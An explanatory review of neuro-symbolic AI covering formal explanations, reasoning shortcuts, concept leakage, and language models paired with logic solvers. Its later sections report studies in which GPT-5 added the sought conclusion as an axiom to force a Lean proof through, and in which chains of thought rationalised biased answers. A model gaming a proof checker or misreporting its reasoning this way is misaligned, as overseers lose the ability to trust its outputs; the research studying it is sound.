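Paul and colleagues also claim that the combined set of pixels is minimal if both steps return minimal sets and the inputs are independent. They treat this as obvious and do not prove it, but it is false in general.

Suppose a network reads one image with two pixels, p and q, each 0 or 1. It outputs A when both are 1, B when p is 1 and q is 0, and C when p is 0. The rule answers yes to A or B. For an image with p = q = 1, the method works as follows:

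1. The network outputs A. If that symbol could vary, it could be C and the answer would be no, so the first step keeps it.
2. Freeing q would allow B, and freeing p would allow C. Guaranteeing an A therefore takes both pixels.

The method returns {p, q}, but {p} is sufficient by itself because the answer is yes whenever p is 1. Both steps returned minimal sets, and there is only one image, so dependence between inputs can't be why the method included q unnecessarily. The second step kept q to separate A from B, a distinction that doesn't affect the rule's output.

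The claim does hold for guarantees over all inputs when the network has only two symbols and can output either, as with the binary digits. Suppose freeing one more pixel allows a 0 to become a 1. The first step kept that image because a different reading could change the answer, and 1 is the only different reading, so freeing the pixel could change the answer. This argument works only if the images outside the reason can vary freely, so it does not extend to guarantees that cover only nearby inputs.

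The Pac-Man network has four symbols (empty, actor, flag and ghost), so its explanations may contain pixels that the answer does not need. They are still sufficient, so the mistake can make an explanation too long but not wrong. The public record of *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI* shows only the original October 2024 version, with no revision that restricts the claim.

One repair would let the first step return weaker statements. "The image is an A or a B" is enough for the rule, and p alone guarantees it. Another repair would run the deletion algorithm on the combined set at the end, checking the final answer instead of the symbol. That would remove q, but each check would involve the network and the rules together, which the method was designed to avoid. Researchers are working on tools that could run such checks, as in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness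 Verification* (*Proceedings of The 19th International Conference on Neurosymbolic Learning and Reasoning*, 2025).

### How far the result goes

All six tasks use tiny images with clean symbols, and the rules fully define the right answer. This gave the hybrids an advantage in accuracy as well as in explanation. No users took part, so the people who built the method judged quality themselves.

The headline comparison also changes both the model and the type of explanation. It compares a guaranteed reason for one model with a SHAP explanation of another, and nobody knows how large a guaranteed reason for the neural model would be. A fairer comparison uses SHAP for both. When Paul and colleagues kept the first step and used SHAP only to explain the chosen Pac-Man cells, the explanation averaged 17.28% of the pixels, far below the neural model's 70.38%. This is decent evidence that the separation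 helps, though the smaller explanation again reflects the first step, since SHAP marked nearly every pixel in the cells it received.

Newer tools might be able to explain the competing neural networks. Boumazouza and colleagues needed about seven seconds per explanation for the traffic-sign network. But their explanations are guaranteed to hold only when each pixel changes by at most 0.01, while the hybrids' explanations hold for changes of any size.

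The method also requires independent inputs, a condition that is hard to meet outside a benchmark. Words in a sentence constrain one another, as do objects in a street scene. Even the Pac-Man grids contain exactly one actor and one flag, so a guarantee over every combination of cells covers grids that never occur. *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints* (Cooper and Amgoud, 2024) shows that ignoring such constraints can produce a very large number of redundant reasons. For example, if a bank approves anyone with savings above 5,000 or savings above 10,000, and treats these as separate features, an applicant with 12,000 has two minimal reasons. The second is redundant because anyone with savings above 10,000 also has savings above 5,000.

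### Reasons made of concepts

No larger test of the hierarchical method seems to have followed. Later work has mostly kept stating reasons in meaningful units but dropped the step down to pixels.

The largest experiments use ordinary image classifiers rather than hybrids. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for minimal sets of named concepts inside these classifiers. They start with 150 to 300 concepts, such as "harbour" and "forest", and find a direction for each one with CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a common space. To test a set of concepts, they erase all the others from the network's internal representation of an image and check whether the network still gives the same answer. For some images of ships, "harbour" alone was sufficient, which shows users that the network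 can rely on the background.

A full test would have to try every combination of the other concepts, present or erased. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring a concept never switches the network's output away from its original answer, so a single run is enough. They support this assumption with experiments but do not prove it, and the guarantee depends on it.

The results also depend heavily on how one erases a concept. For cars that one network classified correctly, a search found an average of 548 minimal sufficient reasons per image with one erasure method, 92 with a second, and none within its limits with a third. For satellite images of lakes that another network mistook for pasture, the average was over 10,000. Canizales and colleagues count which reasons recur across many images, and report that a few short ones cover most of the images. This is useful for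 auditing a classifier, but a person asking about one image could still get thousands of correct answers.

Prototype networks classify images by comparing them with learned examples. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) explains their decisions in terms of their internal features, with a guarantee that no image matching the explanation could get a different class. *Beyond L₂* extends this to newer designs. The hybrid system *Π-NeSy* (2025) derives sufficient justifications and "even if" statements from its rules. In the bank's case, an "even if" statement might be "even if you had missed no payments, the refusal would stand".

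These explanations all stop at the concepts, features or symbols and don't explain how the system got them from the image. *Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* (2026) lists explanation across the boundary between perception and reasoning as an open research direction, and proposes marking which parts of an explanation are guaranteed and which are estimates. Paul and colleagues' faster variant would fit this proposal, because it combines a guaranteed reason over the symbols with a SHAP map for each chosen image. It took about a second on every task.

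## Do the symbols in a hybrid system mean what their names say?

Explanations built from concepts rely on the concepts' names being accurate. Developers choose the names, but training determines what activates each concept, and the training labels usually cover only the final answer. A reasoning shortcut is a solution that gives correct final answers using concepts with unintended meanings. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) review research on these shortcuts in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* and report that they were first observed in early hybrids, including DeepProbLog.

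### Two ways to read a pair of digits

Suppose a network reads handwritten digits one at a time, and every digit is a 0 or a 1. A rule then computes the XOR of two digits, which is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The training data are pairs of images, each labelled only with the XOR. Because the same network reads both images, it has just four consistent ways to read them:

| Reading | A 0 becomes | A 1 becomes | Pairs answered correctly |
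|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | 1 | 4 of 4 |
| Swapped | 1 | 0 | 4 of 4 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 |
| Always 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 of 4 |

Training rules out the last two readings, which fail whenever the digits differ. It cannot distinguish the first two, even with more data, because swapping both digits never changes whether they match.

If training ends with the swapped reading and a user submits a 1 followed by a 0, the trace is "the first digit is 0, the second is 1, they differ, so the answer is 1". The logic is valid and the answer is right, but both digits are wrong.

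A network that looks at both images together can read each of the four pairs as any of the four, which makes 256 possible readings. The pairs 00 and 11 have the same XOR, so the network can read each as either one and still get the right answer. The same is true of 01 and 10. So 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 readings get a perfect score, and 15 of them are shortcuts.

### Pedestrians encoded as red lights

A standard higher-stakes example is a vehicle that must stop exactly when there is a pedestrian or a red light. A network can learn to activate "red light" for both and never activate "pedestrian". The vehicle still stops whenever it should, but when a pedestrian crosses with no traffic light in sight, the explanation wrongly gives a red light as the reason for stopping.

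If the vehicle only uses this one rule, the confusion does not affect its driving. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, consider what happens when engineers reuse the network in an ambulance, which may cross red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. With a person on the road, the network outputs "red light: yes, pedestrian: no", just as it did in the first vehicle. The new rule is correct, but it allows the ambulance to ignore the red light, so the ambulance drives on.

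Formal verification would not catch this. A verifier could correctly prove that the ambulance always stops when the "pedestrian" concept is active, but that concept is never active when a person is on the road. Further training can also spread the problem. If engineers later add a "stop sign" concept and a rule to stop for it, the network may merge stop signs with its already confused concept of red lights.

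### When the answers fix the concepts

Marconato and co-authors worked out how to count shortcuts. Let g be the true concepts in an image, α(g) the concepts the network outputs for them, and β the rule that turns concepts into an answer. The network gets every training answer right when

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The correct reading, α(g) = g, always meets this condition. The number of shortcuts is the number of other maps α that meet it and that the network can learn. This count assumes that an image determines its concepts, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the rules are correct. It includes only deterministic readings, which always turn the same true concepts into the same outputs.

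If a network has no restrictions and its training set contains every combination of concepts, it can map each combination to any combination that leads to the same answer. When M combinations lead to the same answer, this gives M^M possibilities for that answer. In the driving example, three of the four combinations of "pedestrian" and "red light" mean stop and one means go, so 3³ × 1¹ = 27 readings get perfect scores. One of these is the intended reading, and the other 26 are shortcuts.

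Different rules can bring the count to zero. If the answer were 2 × pedestrian + red light, the four combinations would give 3, 2, 1 and 0, so each answer would match only one combination of concepts. At the other extreme, Marra and colleagues describe a task in which the only training signal is that the digits in the first two images must add up to the digit in the third. A network can satisfy this by reading every image as 0.

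The choice of training examples matters too. Suppose a network learns addition from just two examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. It could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 1 and 2 as 4 and still get both sums right, since 3 + 6 = 9 and 1 + 4 = 5. Adding two more examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, removes every shortcut. The network can get 5 + 5 = 10 right only by reading 5 as 5, and the other sums then determine the remaining digits.

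When no deterministic shortcut is left, a theorem by Samuele Bortolotti and co-authors guarantees that any network with perfect answers, given unlimited data, has the right concepts. The theorem also requires a logic in which uncertainty between two situations with different answers makes the system less certain of its answer. Probabilistic logic and some fuzzy logics meet this condition.

Kaifu Wang and co-authors give a quicker test for a single network that reads every image separately. The test checks whether the rule gives different answers for different digits when every input is the same digit. XOR fails because 00 and 11 both give 0. Addition passes because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and so on up to 9 + 9 all give different sums. The test works because a network that reads every 3 as an 8 would read "3 + 3" as "8 + 8" and get the sum wrong. It therefore depends on such repeated digits appearing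 in training. In the example with only 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, addition passes the test but the shortcut remains.

When a task is too large for counting by hand, a tool called countrss can turn the condition into a logical formula and estimate how many solutions it has, though it assumes that the network processes each object separately. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the search for valid readings as a constraint problem and traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints. In XOR, the symmetry is that 0 and 1 can be swapped. Both approaches need only the task, so developers can use them before training.

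### Right answers, wrong concepts

The theory shows that shortcuts are possible, but a network could still learn the intended concepts by luck or because they are easier to learn. Marconato and colleagues tested this in 2023 with DeepProbLog, semantic loss and Logic Tensor Networks. For each method, they trained 30 models on the parity of three bits and another 30 on adding two digits, until their answers were near-perfect. The training data included every combination. All the parity models learned a shortcut, as did 83 to 100% of the addition models, depending on the method.

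When the models had to handle each digit separately, none learned a shortcut. Shortcuts are easier to avoid in three-bit parity than in two-digit XOR, because a shared reader that swaps 0 and 1 in all three digits always changes the parity and so gets every answer wrong.

Reading the digits separately was not enough when the training data left out most combinations. In the MNIST-EvenOdd task, the models saw only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 8 with two even digits and 8 with two odd ones. They could swap even digits for odd ones and still get the training sums right. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of a system's positive outputs that are right with the share of true cases it finds, on a scale from 0 to 100.

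| Task and system | F1 for answers | F1 for concepts |
|---|---|---|
| EvenOdd, DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
| EvenOdd, semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| EvenOdd, Logic Tensor Networks | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, DeepProbLog with concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |

A concept score near zero is much worse than guessing, which would get about one digit in ten right. The models had evidently learned a consistent code with the wrong names attached.

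The driving task, BDD-OIA, uses real dashcam images, 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. Its scores are harder to interpret because some of the concepts are difficult to see. Even a network trained directly on the concept labels scored only 60.3, so the 39.4 from training on answers alone is better compared with that score than with 100.

These measurements date from 2023, but the problem remains open. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues lists ten kinds of remedy. Researchers had tried four of them on BDD-OIA, including concept labels, and none removed every shortcut. The other six had no results there. In October 2026, *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* reported that adding background knowledge about how concepts relate helps only when it resolves an ambiguity that the answers leave,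 as the counting formula would predict.

### Concept leakage

A correctly named concept can also carry information that its name does not cover. This is called concept leakage, and it arises because networks usually output concepts as decimals.

Suppose a model has to tell birch leaves from alder leaves using the single concept "toothed edge". Both species have toothed edges, so the concept should not help. But if training rewards correct species, the network may learn to output 0.95 for birch and 0.85 for alder. A second stage that computes 10 × toothed − 9 then gets 0.5 for birch and −0.5 for alder, which separates them perfectly. The explanation "birch, because the edge is toothed" omits whatever the network used to tell them apart.

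Measuring concept accuracy does not reveal this, since both values round to a correct "yes". Rounding the values before the second stage does reveal it, because both leaves then score 1 and the model calls both birch. If a botanist confirmed that the alder's edge is toothed and set the concept to 1, this correct input would likewise change the model's answer from right to wrong.

Anita Mahinpei and co-authors demonstrated leakage in 2021 with handwritten digits. The only concepts were "this is a 4" and "this is a 5", and the task was to tell even digits from odd ones. For any other digit, both concepts are false, so their values should not reveal whether the digit is even or odd. Yet the concept values predicted this better than chance.

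Passing only rounded values to the second stage blocks this channel, but it also discards the information about uncertainty that probabilistic hybrids need. Fixed rules probably allow less leakage than a trained second stage, because they cannot learn to use the difference between 0.95 and 0.85. Training can still produce a shortcut by adjusting the concept values until the fixed rules give the right answer.

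### Remedies and their costs

The XOR task is a useful first test for a remedy, because only one shortcut has to go.

| Remedy | Does it remove the swapped reading? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels | Yes, one labelled digit is enough | People have to label concepts |
| A second task, such as the sum | Yes | Answers for the second task |
| Reconstruction | No | Another network, which redraws the input |
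| Uncertainty over concepts | No, but it can flag the problem | Several networks, or a more complex one |
| Human correction | Only for the cases a person corrects | Attention to every concept in each case |
| Names from a pretrained model | Yes, if its labels are mostly right | The pretrained model's own errors |

**Concept labels** are the most direct way to make symbols mean what their names say, but a flexible network can learn the labelled combinations of concepts and still get the rest wrong. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations. On BDD-OIA, labels raised the concept score by 21 points and lowered the answer score by 3. They didn't help with left turns, because annotators had marked many relevant concepts as absent when they were present.

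*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reduces the labelling needed by using only a few labelled examples of each concept and making the network classify new images by their similarity to these prototypes. If the concepts form clearly separate clusters inside the network, this reduces the number of shortcuts as much as full labelling does, but pedestrians in street scenes may not form such clear clusters.

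**Extra tasks** work when they break the symmetry. On a small set of digit pairs, models that learned only addition had concept scores of about 0, while models that learned addition and multiplication together scored 98 to 99.8. Choosing a task that helps can be hard. If a network trained on the earlier examples, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, must also say whether the first digit is larger, it can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1. Marconato and colleagues write that asking for the product instead leaves only the intended reading, but with these two examples the network can also read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4, which still gives a sum of 9 and a product of 20. Swapping two digits changes neither their sum nor their product, so a further example such as 5 + 5 is still necessary.

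Developers can sometimes get a similar effect by adding a rule. For example, with a rule that red and green lights exclude each other, a network shown a pedestrian beside a green light can no longer report a red light. But this needs an expert who knows which rule is missing, and some tasks, such as addition, already have a complete set of rules.

**Reconstruction** trains a second network to redraw the image from the concepts. This penalises a network that reads both 3 and 5 as 4, because a 4 could then stand for either picture. It does not prevent a network from swapping 0 and 1, because the second network can learn to draw a 1 whenever it receives a 0. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (2023) shows a model that reconstructs its input but still has the wrong concepts. Redrawing a whole street scene is so difficult that the method is hardly practical there.

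**Uncertainty over concepts** alerts the user to the shortcut without removing it. For a 1 followed by a 0, such a system would ideally give probability 0.5 to each of the readings "1, 0" and "0, 1". *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the general goal, which is to spread belief equally over all the readings that fit the training answers equally well.

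Many hybrids cannot express this, because they treat the digits as independent. If each digit is a 1 with probability 0.5, each of the four pairs gets a probability of 0.25, including "0, 0" and "1, 1". The system then gives the correct XOR a probability of only 0.5. Training penalises that, so it pushes the network towards full confidence in one reading, which may be the wrong one.

A method called BEARS gets around this by training 5 to 10 networks to solve the task with different concepts and averaging their outputs. One network might encode pedestrians as red lights and another might do the reverse, so the average is uncertain about both but still confident about green lights. NeSy-DM uses a single diffusion model, which fills in the concepts step by step so that later ones can depend on earlier ones. Its confidence reflects its accuracy at least as well as that of BEARS. Either method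 can also show people which concepts to label first, which reduces the amount of labelling needed.

**Human correction** of a concept can do harm when the network has learned a shortcut, even if the correction is right. Suppose the swapped network reads "1, 0" as "0, 1", and the user corrects only the first digit. The rule then receives "1, 1", and the answer changes from right to wrong. In the vehicle, a supervisor might notice that there is no red light and switch that concept off. Unless the supervisor also switches "pedestrian" on, the vehicle drives at the person in the road. Corrections are much safer when people check all the concepts that the rule uses. They have a lasting effect only if developers feed them back into training as concept labels.

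If the network has only shuffled the names, developers can look at a few examples and rename the concepts, which would completely fix the swapped digits. Renaming cannot fix a network that has merged pedestrians with red lights, because any new name would still apply to both.

**Pretrained models can supply the names**, which saves people the labelling. A labeller that is right 80% of the time would be enough to choose between two readings of a digit, provided its errors are not systematic. A driving system needs a much better one. Marconato and colleagues cite evidence that pretrained models can get even basic concepts wrong.

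These remedies can also conflict. For example, concept labels train a network to be sure of its concepts, while smoothing stops it from being too sure of any of them. On MNIST-EvenOdd, no single remedy raised the concept score above 54. With both concept labels and a penalty for using too few concepts, Logic Tensor Networks scored 98.6 and DeepProbLog 88.0, but semantic loss scored only 41.5. The way a system connects its rules to its network evidently matters. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (Takemura and Inoue, 2026) reaches the same conclusion with a method that encodes rules and constraints in a single matrix.

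### What remains of "interpretable by design"

Yang (2026), in *Generative Interpretability via Scalable Neuro-Symbolic Models*, makes the strongest recent case for hybrids. Yang wants models to have checkpoints during their computation that people can understand without extra tools and can change with predictable effects. Yang argues that hybrids provide these because symbolic representations are "human-understandable by construction".

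The design does make the effects of changing a concept predictable. If someone switches off "red light" in the vehicle with the shortcut, the rules still run exactly as written, even if the concept doesn't mean what its name says. This is an advantage over a network whose internal variables researchers have to search for.

Understanding does not come from the design in the same way. People can read the words "red light", but whether the concept responds to red lights depends on the training data, the rules and the network. For a few tasks, such as adding digits when one network reads every digit and the examples are varied, there is a proof that accurate answers imply accurate concepts. For most other tasks, the name is a hypothesis about what the concept responds to. Marra and colleagues call a hybrid interpretable by design only if meanings are aligned, and usually nobody has checked this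 in a system trained only on answers.

The hypothesis that a symbol means what its name says is at least easy to test, because people know which pictures should activate a concept named "pedestrian". They have no such expectation for an unnamed unit in an ordinary network. A developer can collect a few hundred street scenes with people but no traffic lights and check which concept responds.

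## Does a language model with a solver explain its own answers?

In most of the hybrids described so far, developers chose the symbols and wrote the rules. A language model can instead write both afresh for each question:

1. The model translates the question into formulas or code.
2. A solver derives an answer from them by fixed rules.
3. The system puts the answer back into words and offers the solver's derivation as the explanation.

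### A valid proof of the wrong answer

Suppose a customer with a nut allergy asks a bakery's chatbot whether the rye loaf contains nuts. The chatbot has two statements to go on:

- Not all of our loaves contain nuts.
- The rye is one of our loaves.

These statements leave the question open. At least one loaf has no nuts, but it may not be the rye. In first-order logic, which has symbols for "there is" (∃) and "for all" (∀), the first statement is

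∃x ( Loaf(x) ∧ ¬Nuts(x) )

or "there is a loaf without nuts". Suppose the model mistranslates it as

∀x ( Loaf(x) → ¬Nuts(x) )

or "every loaf is without nuts". The solver then produces this derivation:

1. Every loaf is without nuts (first premise).
2. The rye is a loaf (second premise).
3. The rye is without nuts (from 1 and 2).

The chatbot tells the customer that the rye has no nuts. With the correct formula, the solver would have proved neither "the rye contains nuts" nor "the rye does not contain nuts", and the chatbot would have answered "uncertain".

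The solver guarantees that line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2. It cannot guarantee that line 1 matches what the bakery wrote, because its input does not include the bakery's sentence. It also cannot guarantee that the derivation is the reason for the answer, because the language model might produce an answer first and then choose formulas that lead to it, or it might ignore the solver's result.

### The first pipelines

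These systems were partly a response to chain-of-thought prompting, in which a language model writes out steps in ordinary language before it answers, though the answer may not depend on those steps. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) had the model write its steps in a formal language and used a solver to compute the answer from them.

Pan, Albalak and colleagues (2023) used four kinds of solver in *Logic-LM* for different kinds of problem. They write that the reasoning is guaranteed to be faithful "as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is unnecessary if "faithful" means only that the derivation describes what the solver computed, since the rye derivation does that too. The condition matters for whether the derivation answers the user's question.

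Their results with GPT-4 show how often it did. All figures are percentages.

| Problems | Correct, chain of thought | Correct, Logic-LM | Formulas that ran | Correct when the formula ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PrOntoQA (artificial puzzles) | 98.8 | 83.2 | 100 | 83.2 |
| ProofWriter (artificial puzzles) | 68.1 | 79.7 | 99.0 | 79.6 |
| LogicalDeduction (ordering objects) | 75.3 | 87.6 | 100 | 87.6 |
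| FOLIO (written by experts) | 70.6 | 78.9 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| AR-LSAT (law school admission test) | 35.1 | 43.0 | 32.6 | 60.0 |

On PrOntoQA, every formula ran, but one answer in six was wrong. The solver's steps were presumably valid, so most of these errors probably came from the translation. On the law school questions, two thirds of the formulas did not run, and the system fell back on a chain of thought, so most of its answers had no derivation. An accurate explanation would have to include whether the answer came from the solver or from a chain of thought.

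Logic-LM can also send the solver's error messages back to the model so that it can revise the formula. On FOLIO, this raised the share of executable formulas from 79.9% to 85.8%, while accuracy on those formulas fell slightly, from 80.4% to 79.9%. Error messages catch syntax errors, but a formula can have correct syntax and the wrong meaning. In one problem, GPT-4 confused "below" with "above" and wrote the constraint Dan > Eve, which no solver would reject.

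In *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 scored 72.5% on FOLIO with a theorem prover and 75.3% with a chain of thought, which was not a significant difference. On ProofWriter, it scored 98.3% with the prover, about 26 points more than with a chain of thought. ProofWriter's short, simple sentences are easy to translate into logic, but its problems average almost 19 premises and so require long deductions.

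The two methods also made different mistakes. In one problem, a person who reads a book gains knowledge, and Harry read *Walden*. The model never wrote down that Harry is a person, so the prover answered "uncertain" when asked whether Harry gained knowledge. With a chain of thought, GPT-4 wrote that nothing suggested that platypuses are reptiles, and then answered "false" instead of "uncertain". It also sometimes inferred "A" from "A implies B" and "B", which a prover cannot do. Overall, the system with the prover missed more of the true and false statements, but when it answered "true" or "false", it was right more often.

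LINC generates ten translations of each problem and takes a majority vote on the answer. Six translations might lead to "true" through different formulas, while the other four lead to another answer. A user who sees only one of the six derivations would not know about the different formulas or the other answer. DeepProbLog has the same problem when it shows a single reading of two digits.

These concerns still apply to better models. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists several limitations of solver-based methods, including brittle translation, lost information and search that grows exponentially with problem size.

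### Newer models and invented premises

Newer models translate much better. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 logic problems, 203 of them from FOLIO. The models worked in Lean, a formal language with a built-in program called the kernel that checks every step of a proof. They translated the premises into axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, and then tried to prove the conclusion or its negation.

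When the models did all of this in one pass and could choose their answers freely, Lean accepted 95 to 99% of their output. Their answers were right 85 to 87% of the time on FOLIO and 70 to 72% on the other problems. When the models answered "true" or "false" instead of "uncertain", they were right 94 to 98% of the time.

Kim and colleagues tested whether the models would distort a translation to make a proof succeed. They told the model to prove the conclusion true in some runs and false in others. With a faithful translation and consistent premises, at most one of these proofs can succeed. Both succeeded on only 7 to 11 of the FOLIO problems, and most of those had errors in the data, usually premises that contradicted one another. When the models could not find a proof, they mostly reported failure.

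One precaution is to fix the translation before the model starts on the proof, but GPT-5 then added axioms to it in 107 of 909 runs. In 59 of the 105 cases that Kim and colleagues analysed, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom. Lean accepts such a proof because every statement follows from itself. GPT-5 tended to add axioms after failed attempts. Comparing the axioms before and after the proof reveals the additions.

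DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed a fixed translation. Its mistakes were already in the translation, so comparing the two stages doesn't reveal them. In one problem, a premise described where a competitor had won, and the conclusion was about which event they had won. DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning included the remark that reading the premise as a statement about the event "would make the theorem trivial", but the model then used that reading. GPT-5 translated the premise correctly, could not derive the conclusion, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It then answered "uncertain" even though Lean had accepted its proof.

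Neither proof explains much. DeepSeek-R1 had already settled the question in the translation, so the proof added almost nothing, and GPT-5's answer did not follow its proof.

These errors are hard to count. Kim and colleagues used another language model, Claude Opus 4.5, to judge the translations, and it missed a case in which DeepSeek-R1 had translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores. It also rated the translations behind 95 of 124 wrong answers as faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, so in each of those cases the rating was wrong, or the problem was ambiguous or mislabelled. Olausson and colleagues had earlier found errors in 22 of 204 FOLIO problems.

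The study mainly compares two ways of using Lean, so it does not settle whether GPT-5 would do better by reasoning in plain text. The gains from 2023 are a poor guide, because GPT-4 was much weaker at plain-text reasoning than current models.

### Translators that correct mistakes

Researchers also use this kind of translation to check reasoning that someone else has written. Suppose a customer argues, "Not all of the loaves contain nuts, so the rye doesn't." The argument is invalid, but if the translator turns its premise into "no loaf contains nuts", Lean will certify it and the mistake will go undetected.

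Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, call this silent correction. They take steps from human-checked mathematical arguments and alter each one in a way that should make it invalid. A translator turns both versions into Lean, and an automated prover tries to prove or refute each translation. If the prover refutes the translation of a valid step, the translator has introduced an error. If it proves the translation of an invalid step, the translator has silently corrected the step. The benchmark has 12,784 steps and altered counterparts, from school arithmetic to olympiad problems.

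The test gives a lower bound on how often a translator is unfaithful:

bound = ½ × R + ½ × P + F

Here R is the share of valid steps whose translation the prover refutes, P is the share of altered steps whose translation it proves, and F is the share of all inputs for which the translator produces nothing usable. Suppose the prover refutes 4 of 100 valid steps and proves 30 of 100 altered ones, and the translator produces nothing usable for 6 of the 200 inputs. The bound is 0.02 + 0.15 + 0.03 = 0.20, so the translator was unfaithful on at least a fifth of the inputs. A weak prover can only lower this figure. The bound depends on most of the original steps being valid and most of the altered ones being invalid.

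Cornish and colleagues tested four translators trained specifically for this task and four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2. All four specialised translators often corrected errors silently, and the ones that handled correct arguments best did this most often. The general-purpose models did it significantly less often. Perhaps the specialised translators had learned mostly from true statements and so came to treat a provable output as a sign of success.

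One correction involved the equation 3ˣ = 5. A translator called Kimina correctly declared x to be a real number in the original problem, but declared it to be a natural number in the altered version. No natural number satisfies the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable.

A translation can pass the test without being faithful. Cornish and colleagues describe an imaginary translator that outputs "0 = 0" for every valid step and "0 = 1" for every invalid one. It would get a perfect score, but its output would explain nothing about the argument.

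### Derivations and chains of thought

Unlike a solver's derivation, a chain of thought can cover the whole process from question to answer, including how the model interpreted a sentence. But the steps in the chain may not be the ones that produced the answer.

Researchers can test this by altering the chain and checking whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes experiments that cut chains short or insert mistakes. If the answer stays the same after a mistake in a crucial step, the model probably did not rely on that step. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the results varied widely, and that larger models tended to be less faithful. It also reports that when researchers biased models towards a wrong answer, the models often wrote chains that rationalised it.

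Those experiments used older models, but the problem persists. Yang treats it as established that a model's written steps do not faithfully reflect its internal computation, citing among others a paper by Iván Arcuschin and co-authors on chains of thought in ordinary use. The problem about Max's design provides a small example. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 concluded "uncertain" in its written reasoning but output "true". The expected answer was "false".

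Another approach, described in *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026), trains a probe to predict from a model's hidden values whether a mathematical problem can be solved, then compares the prediction with the verdict in the written reasoning. A mismatch would suggest that the model had information it did not report. However, the probe learns from the correct labels, so it can show that the information is present but not that the model used it.

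Changing a solver's input has a more predictable effect than changing a chain of thought, because the solver computes its answer from the formulas. If someone replaces the wrong formula about the loaves with the right one, the answer changes from "no nuts" to "uncertain". This advantage applies only to the steps after translation into formulas.

The size of that advantage depends on how much of the difficulty is in the deduction. ProofWriter problems are mostly deduction, so the derivation covers most of the work. In the problem about the competitor, the difficulty was in interpreting one premise, and only the chain of thought gave an account of DeepSeek-R1's choice. It was still useful because it showed that the model had detected the problem with its interpretation.

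### What a proof checker certifies

A proof in Lean can be correct without recording how anyone found it. For example, a proof that some whole number has 1,369 as its square only has to give the number 37. Lean multiplies 37 by 37 and accepts the proof, whether a person remembered the number, a program tried every number from 1 upwards, or a language model guessed.

This is why people can trust a checked proof even if they do not trust its source. Marra and colleagues mention AlphaProof and other systems in which a neural network proposes proofs and a checker such as Lean verifies them. The proof justifies the theorem if the formal statement is the intended one, but it does not explain why the network proposed those steps. It also leaves out failed attempts. In the runs where GPT-5 added the conclusion as an axiom, the final proof would not show that the model had tried and failed to prove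 it without that axiom.

A short proof may also help a reader see why a theorem is true, but the checker does not test for that.

### Agents whose actions pass through checks

Language models increasingly work as agents that take actions as well as answer questions. Marra and colleagues describe "shielding", in which a separate layer checks each proposed action against a formal specification and can restrict, repair or reject it. In Yang's example, an agent that handles refunds has a checkpoint where the company can inspect and change the refund amount before the agent pays.

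If the specification forbids refunds above the recorded price, the check can guarantee that no refund exceeds that price, but not that the recorded price is correct or that the customer deserved the refund.

*Neuro-Symbolic Agents for Regulated Process Automation* proposes a stricter design for industries such as drug manufacturing. Suppose a company finds contamination in a raw material. A formal model of the company's procedure sets the next step, which is to classify the severity as minor, major or critical, and requires the company to notify the regulator of a critical fault. The language model reads the reports and picks a level. Another layer checks that the answer is one of the three levels and that the notification rule holds. If a check fails, that layer prompts the language model again and includes the rule it broke.

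In this design, the agent cannot skip a required approval, because the procedure determines which actions are available at each point. But the agent can classify a critical fault as minor, and that answer would pass both checks.

An auditor therefore needs several explanations, and the paper proposes labelling each part by how well the system can guarantee it:

| Auditor's question | Where the answer comes from | Label |
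|---|---|---|
| Why did the agent classify the severity at this point? | The procedure's current state | Guaranteed |
| Did the classification follow the formal rules? | The record of the checks | Guaranteed for the rules as written |
| Why did the agent choose "minor"? | The language model's stated reasons | Best effort |

The same labels would have helped the bakery's customer. "Guaranteed" would apply to the inference from the two formulas to "the rye is without nuts", and "best effort" to the claim that the formulas match the bakery's statements. The customer would then know to check the translation. However, the proposal is a research agenda, and the paper states that its feasibility remains to be demonstrated.

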